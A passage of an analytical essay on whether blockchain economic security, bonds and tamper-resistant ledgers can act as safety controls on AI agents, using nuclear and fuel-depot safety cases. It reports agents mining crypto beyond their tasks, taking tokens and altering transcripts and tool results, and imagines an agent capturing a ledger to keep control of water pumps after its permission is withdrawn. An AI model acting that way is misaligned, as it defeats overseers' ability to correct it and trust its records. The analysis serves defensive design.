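An attacker who wants only profit measures its goal in dollars, so *m* is 1, which gives the ordinary comparison of costs and gains. If the agent has no further use for money, *m* is zero and no penalty is large enough to deter it.

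Suppose an agent has $1 million and pays $10,000 a month for computing. It could rent a majority of Tarn's hashpower for just over two days for $900,000, but it would then have enough left to run for 10 months instead of 100. If its task will take another five years, it has a reason to hold back, because it would run out of money more than four years before finishing. If its only task is to keep a certain payment out of the record until a deadline tomorrow, the same price gives it no reason to hold back, because it doesn't need the later months.

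Marino and Juels discuss a well-known argument that agents with very different goals would all seek money, because it helps with almost anything. They call money an instrumental goal, meaning something an agent pursues for the sake of something else. If this is right, most agents would guard their savings, and the threat of confiscation would deter them to some extent. But they would value money only as a means, so once capture became the best way to reach an agent's final goal, it would accept a penalty as part of the cost. The argument also implies that agents will try to get more money, which makes limited funds a less dependable barrier.

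The incidents offer little evidence either way. The OpenAI model took tokens because it needed them for a test, which fits the idea of money as a means to an end. The Alibaba agent's mining had no obvious connection to its tasks. Deterrence depends on how an agent chooses between keeping money and reaching its goal, and neither agent faced that choice. The same uncertainty applies to any bond an agent might post as a promise of good behaviour.

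Wu describes an experiment in which the Bitcoin Policy Institute put open-ended questions about money to 36 language models in 9,000 scenarios. The models chose stablecoins for payments 53% of the time and bitcoin for long-term savings 79% of the time. An agent that kept its savings in bitcoin would lose money if Bitcoin collapsed, much like Nakamoto's greedy attacker. But the experiment didn't test whether the prospect of losing money would change what the models did.

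When a person directs the agent, the motives and savings that matter are that person's, and the standard models apply as well as they ever did. An agent that goes beyond its instructions, as agents at Alibaba and OpenAI did, is a harder case.

People who don't mind losing money may still fear prison, a lawsuit or disgrace. An agent has no legal identity, so a court can't fine it or lock it up. Marino and Juels argue that there may be no way to identify or switch off an agent that operates under a pseudonym or runs on computers that no single company controls, and that its victims would have no clear way to recover their losses. Shutting an agent down is the nearest equivalent to prison, but that threat deters only an agent that must keep running to achieve its goal. It may not deter an agent if another copy can finish the job.

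This changes little for attacks with rented hashpower, because the attacker in Moroz and colleagues' war of attrition model is already anonymous and can give up without penalty. It matters more for bribery and very large purchases, where systems were thought safe partly because registered companies would refuse to get involved and courts might take away the profits.

### What an agent still depends on

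A sceptic could object that an agent also depends on people and companies outside the blockchain. Somebody set it up, somebody owns the computers it runs on, and it usually needs an exchange to convert its coins into anything else. These people and companies have legal identities, even if the agent doesn't.

Good evidence supports this view. Wu reports that most agents operate with spending limits and a list of approved actions, and that existing rules can make a company responsible for an agent it deploys. At Alibaba, an ordinary firewall detected the mining. After the Binance theft, a few companies froze about 40% of the stolen money. Marino and Juels accept that exchanges, stablecoin issuers and the public record of payments can all help investigators, and that Ethereum's users have reversed a theft before. They also acknowledge the objection that the harms they describe are familiar blockchain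 crimes committed by a new kind of culprit. They answer that agents can commit these crimes on a much larger scale and may have goals their developers did not intend.

The controls have gaps. Spending limits don't help when an agent uses a wallet it has no permission to touch. Wu considers it unresolved who is responsible when an anonymous developer runs an agent on decentralised infrastructure. The companies that acted after the Binance theft could freeze stablecoins but not bitcoin or ether, so how much anyone can recover depends on which asset the money is held in. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, name "unstoppable autonomous agents" as a possible danger of combining crypto and AI, but say that researchers have yet to work out which such threats are realistic.

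An agent would depend most on other people when attacking the targets that are already the most expensive to capture, so this dependence protects cheap targets least. To outmine Bitcoin from outside, an agent would need over a million machines and several gigawatts of electricity. Somebody would have to sign the contracts, and the chip makers and power companies could ask questions or refuse. The agent could act through a company or a hired representative, but the law could reach them. To attack a small coin, it may need only an account on a rental market that Culver described as totally anonymous. The buyer of 19.3 million Arbitrum votes spent 5 ether.

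After the Binance theft, the FBI asked exchanges to block transactions linked to the thieves' addresses. According to Radcliffe, it also asked node operators, the people who run a blockchain's computers. If enough miners or validators complied, the thieves could not move the remaining coins. The same method could stop an unidentified agent, as long as people know its addresses. But it would be the same sustained censorship that capturing a network makes possible, and an agent that had already won a majority could add its blocked payments to the chain itself.

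## Proposals that rest AI safety on economic incentives

Several groups of researchers have proposed that an AI agent, or the company behind it, put down a deposit and forfeit it if the agent misbehaves. Other proposals use a blockchain to store permissions or safety records, such as a log of what an agent did. Unlike a deposit, a log is useful even if the agent doesn't care about money, as long as nobody can rewrite it.

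### Bonds for AI agents

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, considers how artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, might emerge from a network of less capable agents that trade with each other. In its example, one agent divides up the work on a financial report, a second finds the company filings, a third extracts the figures and a fourth analyses the trend. None of them could write the report alone. People might not notice when such a network became generally intelligent, so the paper proposes regulating the market in which the agents trade, as well as making each agent safe.

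Before accepting a high-consequence task, an agent would have to deposit a bond in an escrow account run by a smart contract. If an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently, the contract would pay the bond to the injured party or into an insurance pool. The paper doesn't say how large the bond should be.

An overseer has to judge whether an agent was malicious or negligent, whereas the contradictory votes that slashing punishes can be identified without judgment. An agent that could fool the overseer would therefore get its bond back, however large it was. The paper also proposes that AI judges decide whether agents have fulfilled their contracts, and warns that these judges would need protection from manipulation.

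The bond is a small part of the plan, which lists 27 measures in four layers. It belongs to the first layer, market design, along with activity ledgers and automatic halts to trading. The second layer sets minimum standards for each agent, such as a reliable way to shut it down. The third covers monitoring by people and software, and the fourth covers law, insurance and international agreements. Tomašev and colleagues say that no single measure is likely to be enough, but that the layers together would give robust protection if their failures were largely unrelated.

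A bond gives little protection unless some of the other measures also work. One is insulation, which separates the market from the open internet, the real financial system and critical infrastructure. Without it, a $1 million bond wouldn't deter a profit-seeking agent that could use its task to make $5 million elsewhere. But a fully sealed market would be of little use, because its value comes from affecting the real world. The paper calls this the leakage problem. It suggests having people approve any action with outside effects, but concedes that a capable system might overwhelm or manipulate them.

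Every agent in the market, including any created by other agents, would also need a cryptographic identifier linked to its owner's verified legal identity. Otherwise an agent with a ruined reputation could return under a new name. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) makes a similar point and adds that a stake tied to an agent's volume of business raises the cost of misconduct.

These conditions describe a supervised market with a gatekeeper. Bonds could restrain agents whose owners register them, but not an anonymous agent that stays outside the market and rents hashpower.

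The market that Tomašev and colleagues propose needs some central machinery for enforcement. They warn that powerful people or the network of agents could capture this machinery and then disable the safety measures, bypass them or use them as weapons. The paper calls for ways to keep the people in charge accountable but doesn't offer a specific design.

If the bonds were on a captured blockchain, the majority could keep the overseer's finding out of the record, much as colluding validators can block their own slashing. If the activity ledger and automated contracts were on the same chain, they would fail together with the bonds, undermining the assumption that failures are unrelated. However, the paper's proposal doesn't require an open blockchain. A company or regulator could run the ledger, and an attacker would then have to corrupt or break into that organisation instead of buying stake.

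### Oversight that depends on a ledger

Three months earlier, *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) had described the kind of market this plan assumes. They expect agents to trade freely in the human economy unless someone designs the market differently. A crash among fast-moving agents could then spread to everyone else. One remedy they consider is a separate currency for agents, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money.

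The paper proposes three tiers of oversight. AI overseers would watch the market and enforce simple rules, a second automated system would freeze suspicious accounts and collect evidence, and human experts would decide the hardest cases. The paper says the whole system's efficacy "hinges" on immutable ledgers and standardised audit trails. If somebody captured the ledger and removed entries, all three tiers would rely on the same false record.

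The proposal for identity depends less on any one blockchain. An agent that works for a company or government for years could have an identifier anchored on Bitcoin, while a temporary agent could use a cryptographic key with no blockchain. Some activities would also require proof that a unique human was behind an account, so that one person couldn't claim many people's benefits. An attacker with a majority of Bitcoin's hashpower could block changes to identity records anchored there.

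*Virtual Agent Economies* treats incentives and ledgers as insufficient. It says AI overseers can't be effective on their own, and calls for liability laws and regulators who can revoke an agent's credentials. It also recommends small supervised trials first, such as one managing a university campus's energy grid.

### Deposits paid by the company behind the agent

An agent may not care about losing money, but the company that sells it usually does. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) built a system in which the company stands to lose a deposit.

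The company makes promises that software can check, for instance that an email assistant will write only to people on a list. In one example, the company deposits a reserve of 1 ether and sets a payout of 0.1 ether for each proven violation. A user who thinks the agent broke a promise files a claim with a deposit, which is meant to discourage false claims. An independent verifier checks the agent's activity log. If the company doesn't produce a log that matches the stored evidence within three days, the user wins.

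On three sets of test tasks, the system detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one, with a false-positive rate of 6.7%. When the agents recorded permissions and actions in a more structured form, the detection rate rose to 79.8% and the false-positive rate to 7.4%.

At the lower detection rate, a $100,000 penalty has an expected cost of $63,600, so a company that gained $70,000 from a violation would still profit on average. A company that knew which violations the checks missed would face a smaller risk. The reserve in the example covers only ten payouts, after which users have to wait for more money. The payouts are in ether, so a fall in its price would also reduce the penalty.

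Hua and colleagues assume that the ledger is "live and correct", that the verifier is honest and that the agent can't alter the software that records its actions. An attacker who captured the ledger could block claims until the filing deadline had passed. Hua and colleagues present the system as an addition to existing measures that prevent harm. It would compensate users after harm occurred but wouldn't restore, for example, a deleted database.

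*Quantifying Trust* (2026) proposes a similar combination of escrow, collateral and optional insurance, and compares it to the performance bonds that building contractors post. An attacker who controlled the escrow could release the money early or withhold it. Insurance gives the user another source of compensation, as long as the insurer doesn't use the same captured record to decide claims.

*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that agents deposit computing time instead of money. This might deter an agent that needs computing time to keep running but has no other use for money. The paper also considers reputation and escrow, but leaves the detailed design for later. Its formal results assume that an agent's spending limits are faithfully enforced, which would no longer be true after a capture.

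### Logs that nobody can quietly rewrite

Agents have already tampered with their own records. Hua and colleagues cite an investigation into an attack by OpenAI agents on the AI platform Hugging Face. METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, carried out the investigation and found agents researching ways to alter their transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts reviewed, agents had changed the results that their software tools returned.

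The insurance system regularly stores a hash of the log on a blockchain. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits an entry, so it can be used to detect later tampering but not to check whether the original entries were true. The log itself stays with the company because it may contain private information.

An attacker who rewrote recent blocks could remove a fingerprint so that a different one could be recorded in its place. The system partly guards against this by also sending the user a signed fingerprint after every new entry. A user who kept the latest fingerprint could still show that the log had changed, even if the captured blockchain never paid the claim.

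Other proposals for tamper-resistant logs don't depend on economic incentives. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists four ways to verify what AI developers do: audit trails that are difficult to falsify, audits by people, checks built into hardware and protection for whistleblowers. It mentions cryptography as a possible way to secure the audit trails, so capturing a blockchain would affect them only if somebody stored them on one.

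### A public register of agents

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes a standard way for agents from different organisations to find and assess each other on Ethereum and compatible blockchains. The standard has three registries, one for agents' identities, one for client feedback and one for independent checks of agents' work.

The standard matches the strength of protection to the value at risk, which is low for ordering a pizza and high for making a medical diagnosis. Developers can rely on client feedback, on validators who stake money and repeat the agent's work, or on proof from secure hardware. A developer could choose staked money as the only protection for a task. The standard leaves rewards and slashing to the validation service the developer uses.

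The registries for identity and feedback went live on Ethereum on January 29, 2026. For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every entry on three blockchains up to May 13. They found no working deployment of the registry for independent checks, the part that would use stakes.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
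| Agents with a valid registration file and a live service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated fake identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left without valid feedback after removing flagged reviews | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting a review | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

According to *AgentValve* (2026), more than 98% of feedback records include neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. A single top score is enough to lift the median rated agent above 90, a plausible threshold for trusting it.

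These ratings became unreliable without anyone capturing Ethereum. Its validators keep reviews on the record but don't check whether the reviewer ever used the agent. Misleading someone who trusts the ratings therefore costs a few cents, even though a third of Ethereum's stake would cost billions of dollars. An attacker who captured Ethereum could also block new reviews or erase recent ones.

The registry also lets owners transfer an agent's identity, and it doesn't require a verified legal owner, which *Distributional AGI Safety* makes a condition of entry. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists the lack of fake-resistant agent identities as an unsolved problem. Ethereum's *ERC-8126* would add security checks for registered agents and give each one a risk score from 0 to 100. These scores would help only if the checks were sound, and an attacker who captured the blockchain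 could keep a bad score from appearing.

Cryptographic proof that a model produced a given output could provide stronger evidence than ratings or stakes. Xia and colleagues rank such proof above guarantees that depend on economic incentives, but it is slow to produce. One system took almost 15 minutes for a language model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour). That is too slow for an agent that has to respond within a second, which helps explain the interest in stakes.

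### Weekly signatures for AI hardware

In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin considered what regulation he would support if dangerous AI might be only a few years away. His first choice was legal liability for the people who use, deploy or develop AI, and perhaps for the owners of equipment that an AI takes over. If that proved too weak, he wanted the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years, to give people time to prepare.

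Industrial AI hardware would contain a trusted chip that let it keep running only if three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties, all signed every week. The same signatures would work for every device, so the bodies couldn't authorise one company's machines while stopping another's. Buterin added that, "if desired", the chip could also require proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain.

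Without that option, the proposal relies on the three bodies to make good decisions and on the chips to resist tampering, not on economic incentives. Publishing the signatures would make it harder to authorise some machines in secret, but would also make the hardware depend on the blockchain.

An attacker who captured that blockchain couldn't forge the signatures, so it couldn't keep the machines running if one of the bodies refused to sign. But it could prevent valid signatures from being recorded, which would stop the affected hardware everywhere within about a week. That power could appeal to an attacker with an outside motive.

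Buterin says that liability and hardware controls such as the signatures both have holes and can only be temporary, because a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years. He wants the extra time used to build better defences against hacking, engineered diseases and manipulation.

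## Can economic security count as a safety control?

Several of these proposals would keep safety records or bonds on a ledger protected by economic incentives. Anyone who relied on such a ledger to contain an AI agent would be treating those incentives as a safety control, which is a measure that people have evidence to rely on to prevent or limit a specified harm from a specified threat. Engineers at nuclear plants and fuel depots have long had to show that their controls can be relied on in this way, and their tests apply fairly well to blockchains.

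### What engineers ask of a control

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the practice in 1965. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises AI developers for concentrating their safety cases on the moment of release. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and a test flight without a crash is only part of the evidence. Similarly, a blockchain's record of never having been captured is only part of the case for its security.

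The case needs a stated threat. Nuclear regulators call this a design-basis threat, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Design-basis threat (DBT)* defines as a description of the adversary that a security system has to stop. The US Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope* describes trained attackers, "willing to kill or be killed", who may enter at several points with automatic weapons and explosives, get help from an insider, and use vehicle bombs or a cyberattack. By this standard, "secure against attackers" would be far too vague, and a better start would be "secure against an attacker who can spend $10 million within a month and has no accomplices among the validators".

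The control must then stop that adversary. After a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield fuel depot in England in 2005 and the vapour cloud exploded, *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (Process Safety Leadership Group, 2009) set out what counts as a layer of protection. A layer has to detect the danger, determine what to do and act in time. A tank alarm is not a layer by itself, because it also needs an operator who responds and a valve or pump that still works.

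A layer must also be independent of the other layers and of whatever caused the problem. If a tank's gauge sticks, an alarm that reads the same gauge won't go off. *Successive evolutions of the Defence in depth concept* (Poulat, 2013), an International Atomic Energy Agency presentation, lists the independent effectiveness of each level as a necessary part of layered defence.

Engineers need to know how a control fails and which harms it doesn't cover. For example, the wall around a fuel tank can keep spilled petrol out of the soil, but it can't stop a vapour cloud from forming. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that traditional safety cases depend on clear boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing, all of which modern AI systems lack. Open blockchains share some of these problems, since anyone can attach a new bridge or lending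 service and change what an attacker could gain.

Finally, somebody has to keep checking both the control and the threats it faces. The Process Safety Leadership Group asks how a layer's performance could get worse, what to check, how often, and how to confirm that the checks happen. The NRC regularly reviews its threat descriptions and revises them when the threats change. Without this follow-up, a safety case can turn into what engineers call "paper safety", a document that merely approves decisions already made.

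### The argument in steps

An argument for relying on economic security against a particular adversary would have these premises:

1. Capturing the system costs more than the adversary can spend.
2. Alternatively, capture costs more than the adversary would gain, and the adversary cares about the loss.
3. The cost stays high enough for as long as people rely on the system.
4. Where the cost includes a penalty, someone identifies the culprit and imposes the penalty in time.
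5. The adversary has no cheaper way to cause the same harm.

Economic security can count as a safety control only if the adversary can't raise the money for an attack, or if it would lose money by attacking and that loss would deter it. In either case, the cost of an attack must stay high enough over time, and there must be no cheaper way to capture the system.

### What the adversary can spend

A limited budget is most convincing as a barrier when the network is large and the attacker is poor. The budget has to cover the most money the attacker needs at any one time, such as the $150 million for machines on Tarn, even if the attacker would later get all of it back.

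But nobody knows an unidentified adversary's budget, and it can change quickly. Beanstalk's attacker borrowed $1 billion for a few seconds. The Binance thieves took about as much money as capturing Bitcoin would cost, by some estimates. An agent may also have owners, partners or stolen accounts that nobody has connected with it.

However, every design-basis threat has an upper limit. The nuclear regulation lists hand-carried weapons and vehicle bombs, but not tanks or aircraft. A plant's owner can still usefully show that the defences hold against an attack of the size described. A network's users could likewise choose a budget, explain why they chose it and review it as agents get richer. Their claim would cover only adversaries within that budget. It would also be harder to support than the nuclear one, because an attacker can gather money more discreetly than it can assemble an armed force.

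### Whether the adversary minds losing money

The nuclear regulation requires a plant to be able to stop attackers physically, because the threat of prison won't deter people who are willing to die. Financial penalties may similarly fail to deter an agent that has no further use for money.

A safety case that relies on the threat of loss to deter an agent would need evidence about the agent's motives, showing that it values what it would lose more than what it would achieve by attacking. If the agent's developers understood those motives well enough to rule out an attack, they would have much less need for the deterrent.

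This objection is strong but doesn't rule out deterrence. Predicting that an adversary will avoid a loss takes less evidence than showing that it is trustworthy. A fine can deter a dishonest trader, and an agent with bills to pay may act to protect its savings. When people use an AI agent to steal, it is usually clear that they want money. Deterrence can therefore count as a safety control against a threat defined as "people who want money".

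An economic penalty should get no credit as a safety control against an agent whose goals nobody has established, because the penalty may not matter to the agent. The fuel industry treats one person's check on another's work the same way. Such checks can reduce errors, but the Process Safety Leadership Group allows no credit for them if there is doubt about whether they would work.

### A cost that can fall

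Buncefield's vapour cloud formed in calm weather. Wind would have helped disperse it, so an analyst may account for how often the wind blows. The Process Safety Leadership Group treats outside factors like this separately from protection layers and recommends cautious figures for uncertain ones. The people who run a network don't control the price of its coin either. The price is less dependable than the weather in one respect, because trouble on the network can lower it just when an attacker wants to buy, whereas an overflowing tank doesn't affect the wind.

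The value at risk can also rise while the cost of capture stays the same. Budish calls Nakamoto's form of trust memoryless, because a network is only as secure as the computing power behind it at that moment. Customers' trust in a company's brand, by contrast, builds up over years and is worth more than the company's last 24 hours of advertising. Stake falls somewhere in between, because it stays locked up for a time and others can see how long it has been there.

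Users can deal with a changing cost by leaving a margin. In one of the Process Safety Leadership Group's examples, petrol enters a tank at up to 1,200 cubic metres an hour, and the automatic cut-off takes two minutes to stop the flow. In that time, another 40 cubic metres raise the level by 8 centimetres, so the cut-off has to start at least 8 centimetres below the overflow point. The operator's alarm is set another 20 centimetres lower because the operator needs five minutes to respond.

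A network's users could set an alarm on the cost of capture in the same way. Suppose they want protection from an adversary with $10 million, the cost could fall by 20% a day, and they need three days to move their records elsewhere. The cost at the start must be at least

$10 million / 0.8³ ≈ $19.5 million

Users should start moving their records when the cost of an attack falls to a set threshold above what the adversary can afford. This lets people monitor whether the attack is still unaffordable. But setting the threshold requires a realistic estimate of how fast the token's price can fall. Luna, for example, lost nearly all its value in less than two weeks. Users also need somewhere else to keep the records.

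### A penalty that comes too late or not at all

Slashing can meet all the requirements of a protection layer when validators sign conflicting votes. The signatures reveal the offence, the rules specify the penalty, and the software imposes it. This holds only within the limits that Budish and colleagues proved for message delays, inactive stakers and the attacker's share of the stake.

Halting a blockchain is harder to punish, because a validator that stops responding may not be at fault. Budish calculated how much an attacker would lose by halting Ethereum under the rules in force in April 2024.

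| Length of the halt | Attacker's loss, as a share of all honest stake |
|---|---|
| One day | 0.09% |
| Two days | 0.37% |
| One week | 4.68% |
| Two weeks | 20.53% |

The attacker would first need more than a third of the total stake, which would be expensive. But the penalty for a short halt would take very little of that stake. If a safety system needed a new entry to become final within an hour, a one-day halt could do all the harm the attacker wanted.

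The penalty does rise steeply with the length of a halt. A two-week halt costs more than 200 times as much as a one-day halt, so the penalty works much better against long halts than short ones. Designers can also make machines obey an agent only while they keep receiving fresh proof of its permission, so that a halt in the record disables the agent instead of leaving it in charge. But an attacker who wants to stop the machines could then do so by halting the record, as with Buterin's weekly signatures.

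A penalty can't undo physical damage. If an agent floods a town, confiscating its stake may discourage the next attack, but the control has already failed to protect that town.

### Cheaper ways to the same harm

Engineers at fuel depots have sometimes underestimated the risk of an accident by considering only one cause. *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020), a paper from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, describes five ways to overfill a tank. The gauge can stick, operators can open the valves to the wrong tank, operators can miscalculate the free space, the ship can send too much fuel, or a valve can fail to close.

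In Chambers's example, operators fill tanks 50 times a year and choose the wrong tank once in every 200 attempts. Without other protection, this mistake alone could cause an overflow every four years, even with a perfect gauge. Analysts who examine each cause separately and design only for the worst one get too little protection, because the other causes add to the total risk.

With a deliberate attacker, the cheapest route matters most. If there are *n* ways to cause the harm, costing *c*₁ to *c*ₙ, the protection is worth no more than

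min(*c*₁, *c*₂, …, *c*ₙ)

The hardest premise to establish is that an attacker has no cheaper option than buying a majority. Raising the price of a majority from $40 million to $400 million does nothing to stop an attacker who can exploit a software bug for $300,000. The incidents and studies already described include bugs, bribes, borrowed votes and stolen accounts, and nobody can be sure that the list is complete.

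Safety engineers can't prove that they have thought of every accident either. They search systematically and keep what Feakins and colleagues call a hazard log, a running list of dangers and the people responsible for dealing with them. A blockchain's users could do the same, testing the software for bugs and checking who controls its main accounts. That is a reasonable way to protect a system, but the published price of a majority would no longer be enough to support the safety case, which would also depend on those tests and checks.

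### Three adversaries

Skerry is a hypothetical proof-of-stake network on which several water companies record which AI agents may control their pumps. When a company withdraws an agent's permission, the agent can still control the pumps until the withdrawal is recorded on Skerry. The safety case has to show that an attacker can't prevent the withdrawal from being recorded.

Honest validators have staked coins worth $40 million. An outsider who buys and stakes another $42 million will hold slightly more than half of the total, enough to censor the withdrawal. Newly staked coins don't carry voting power for the first 30 days. After an attack, there is a 75% chance that Skerry's users agree to destroy the attacker's stake. Otherwise the attacker sells its coins for what it paid. Its expected loss is therefore 0.75 × $42 million = $31.5 million.

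The first adversary is a criminal gang with $60 million that could make $5 million by blackmailing the water companies. The second is an agent with $500,000 whose only goal is to keep control of the pumps, and which has no other use for its money. The third is an agent with the same goal and $60 million.

| Adversary | At today's price | After the coin falls by 90% | If a $300,000 route exists |
|---|---|---|---|
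| Profit-seeking gang with $60 million | Deterred, because it would expect to lose far more than $5 million | Attacks, because its expected loss is only $3.15 million | Attacks |
| Goal-driven agent with $500,000 | Priced out | Still priced out, because it needs $4.2 million | Attacks |
| Goal-driven agent with $60 million | Neither deterred nor priced out | Neither deterred nor priced out | Attacks |

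The gang can afford the attack but decides against it. If more water companies joined Skerry and the blackmail became worth $35 million, the gang would attack, even if Skerry's validators and the price of the coin stayed the same.

The agent with $500,000 hasn't attacked because it can't afford to, so the companies can't infer from its inaction that it has good intentions or predict what it would do with more money. If it doubled its money every three months, it could afford the $42 million in about 19 months. Well before then, someone would have to review the claim that it is priced out.

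The agent with $60 million can cover the cost, but the 30-day wait might stop it. If a company can withdraw the agent's permission within a week, the agent must have bought its stake in advance. During the wait, everyone can see that Skerry's total stake is about to double, and the companies could move their permissions to another system before the agent can vote with its new stake.

This response requires the companies to notice the purchase, interpret it correctly and have the other system ready. An agent that spread its purchases over two years and a thousand accounts could make the growing stake look like a sign of Skerry's popularity.

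### Deterrence, price, delay and detection

People often use "secure" to describe all the different outcomes for Skerry's adversaries. Separating these outcomes shows what a network's economics can provide.

| Protection | How it works | What economic security provides |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | The adversary could attack but chooses not to | Some, if the adversary values money and expects to lose more than it gains |
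| Price barrier | The adversary wants to attack but can't afford to | A barrier up to a stated budget, while the price holds and no cheaper route exists |
| Delay | The adversary has to wait | Some, where new validators join a queue or machines are scarce, but almost none against borrowed votes |
| Detection | Other people find out about the attack | Public records of stake and votes, but not the names or motives behind them |

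Deterrence and the price barrier come from the cost of capture. Delay comes from the network's rules and the supply of machines, so a higher coin price doesn't necessarily add delay. A proof-of-stake network with no queue could be expensive to capture, but a buyer who already had the coins could still capture it within minutes.

Some attacks are easier to see in public records than others. Anyone can see a large new stake, but a miner can build a competing branch in secret and publish it only when it is ready to replace the honest one, so the victims learn about the attack as it succeeds. The Process Safety Leadership Group discusses a similar limit on detectors for petrol vapour at fuel depots. A detector is only part of a protection layer, because someone must still stop the overflow before the vapour cloud reaches a flame.

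Deterrence is the hardest of the four to check. An engineer can test a valve by closing it, but a network's users can't safely test whether its penalty would deter a well-funded agent.

### The best case in its favour

Economic security can be useful even if it doesn't stop every adversary. It makes attacks more expensive, and an agent that has to raise $42 million must trade, borrow or steal on a scale that gives banks, exchanges and its own operator more chances to notice. Economic security also leaves a public record of stakes and votes that investigators can examine without permission. Queues and shortages can give people days or months to respond.

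Economic security can also fail for different reasons from the other safeguards. Neither a mistake in training an AI model nor a tired human reviewer makes it cheaper for an agent to buy a stake in a network. Suppose that a company's reviewers miss one harmful agent in 10, and that one harmful agent in 10 can afford to capture Skerry. Multiplying the two suggests that only one harmful agent in 100 gets past both.

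That multiplication is valid only if the agents the reviewers miss are as likely to be able to afford the attack as the ones they catch. An agent that is good at deceiving reviewers may also be good at deceiving investors, so most of the agents they miss could be rich enough to attack. If nine out of 10 of them were, the price barrier would stop only one in 10 of the missed agents, and nine harmful agents in 100 would get through. Skill at finding software flaws causes the same problem, because an agent might use it both to escape a company's controls and to steal the money for an attack.

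It also matters whether safeguards share equipment. Under the fuel industry's simplest rule, a bond, an activity log and a list of permissions would count as a single layer of protection if they were all on the same blockchain.

British safety law offers another argument for keeping a weak barrier. It requires operators to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". According to Feakins and colleagues, an operator may stop when further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. The extra protection costs very little for a company that already uses a public ledger, so this principle favours keeping the barrier.

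The amount of credit should still be modest. The Process Safety Leadership Group lets analysts credit a protective instrument that doesn't meet the formal standard with reducing risk by at most a factor of 10. It also warns that people may take less care when they know someone else will check their work. Similarly, a company that thought its ledger was secure might review its agents less carefully and end up less safe than if it had given the ledger no credit.

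### How money works beside law and supervision

Banks, insurers and builders all use money to make other people safer, but none of them relies on money alone. A bank's capital is its owners' money, which absorbs the first losses and so gives the owners a reason to be careful. Supervisors also inspect the bank and restrict what it does, and they can close it. The police and courts deal with managers who steal.

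Insurance mainly pays for harm after it happens. Insurers can demand precautions or charge careless customers more, but policies commonly exclude harm the customer causes on purpose. A builder's performance bond compensates a client if the builder doesn't finish the work, and the issuer can then sue the builder to recover the money. Both arrangements depend on contracts that courts will enforce.

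Budish explains the advantage of this arrangement using the example of two people who want to make a deal. One must hand over assets worth *V*, which the other could keep. Without courts, the first person refuses and both lose the benefit of the deal. If a court can establish who cheated, return the assets and impose a large fine, the second person does better by being honest. Most deals never reach the court, so one court can protect a huge number of them.

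The costs per dollar of honest business are:

- with police and courts: *F*/*H* + *c*
- with a blockchain that relies only on the flow cost of an attack: *V*/*H*

Here *F* is the fixed cost of police and courts, *H* is the amount of honest business, *c* is the cost of guards and checks per dollar of that business, and *V* is now what an attacker could gain. As *H* grows, the fixed cost per dollar shrinks. The blockchain's cost per dollar falls only if *V* grows more slowly than *H*.

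Budish estimates that trust in the US financial system costs at most about $1 trillion a year, including spending on police, courts and prisons. The system handles at least $1 quadrillion in transactions, so the cost is no more than 0.1% of their value. In Budish's main example, a network like Bitcoin that relied only on recurring spending for security would have to spend the world's entire yearly economic output to protect itself from a $40 billion attack.

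Protection costs far less if attackers also lose their machines or stake. Protecting a network from a $100 billion attack would then cost just over $100 billion a year, instead of about two and a half times the world's output. But something has to cause that loss. Budish considers only a collapse of the coin, slashing, and legal punishment, and relying on legal punishment would make the network depend on the kind of authority it was designed to do without.

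The contrast is especially clear with collateral, which staking imitates. A bank has good reason not to cheat on a deal worth less than its general assets if a court can make it pay from those assets. The assets keep earning a return in the meantime, so Budish estimates that using them as security costs less than 1% of their value a year, and probably less than 0.01% of the value of the transactions they support. A banker who cheats can go to prison as well as lose the collateral, whereas slashing can only take the attacker's stake.

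Tomašev and colleagues propose bonds for AI agents that follow the older pattern, with legal liability and insurance behind them. They also describe how market incentives could make agents less safe. Safety checks use computing power and slow an agent down, so careful agents could lose customers to careless ones. Their remedy is a safety certificate that lets careful agents charge more. Someone has to set the standard for that certificate and withdraw the certificate from agents that no longer meet the standard.

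Some harms are too large for any bond to cover. Feakins and colleagues note that if an AI model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, a standard risk assessment would have to treat the severity as infinite. Even a $1 billion deposit would not change that calculation, and there might be nobody left to collect it. Supervisors have to be able to stop the system before it causes such harm.

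A defender of economic security could reply that the law also has serious gaps. Courts are slow, their authority ends at national borders, and they can't punish an agent that nobody can identify or a government that protects its hackers. A slashing rule applies to anyone with a stake, wherever they are, and nobody has to identify them first. These advantages matter against an attacker with a moderate stake and something to lose.

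Penalties are much less useful against the largest attackers. An attacker with two thirds of the stake can block its own penalty. Budish concludes that something outside the network, probably the law, would then have to step in, but leaves unanswered what an open blockchain adds if it ultimately depends on outside authority.
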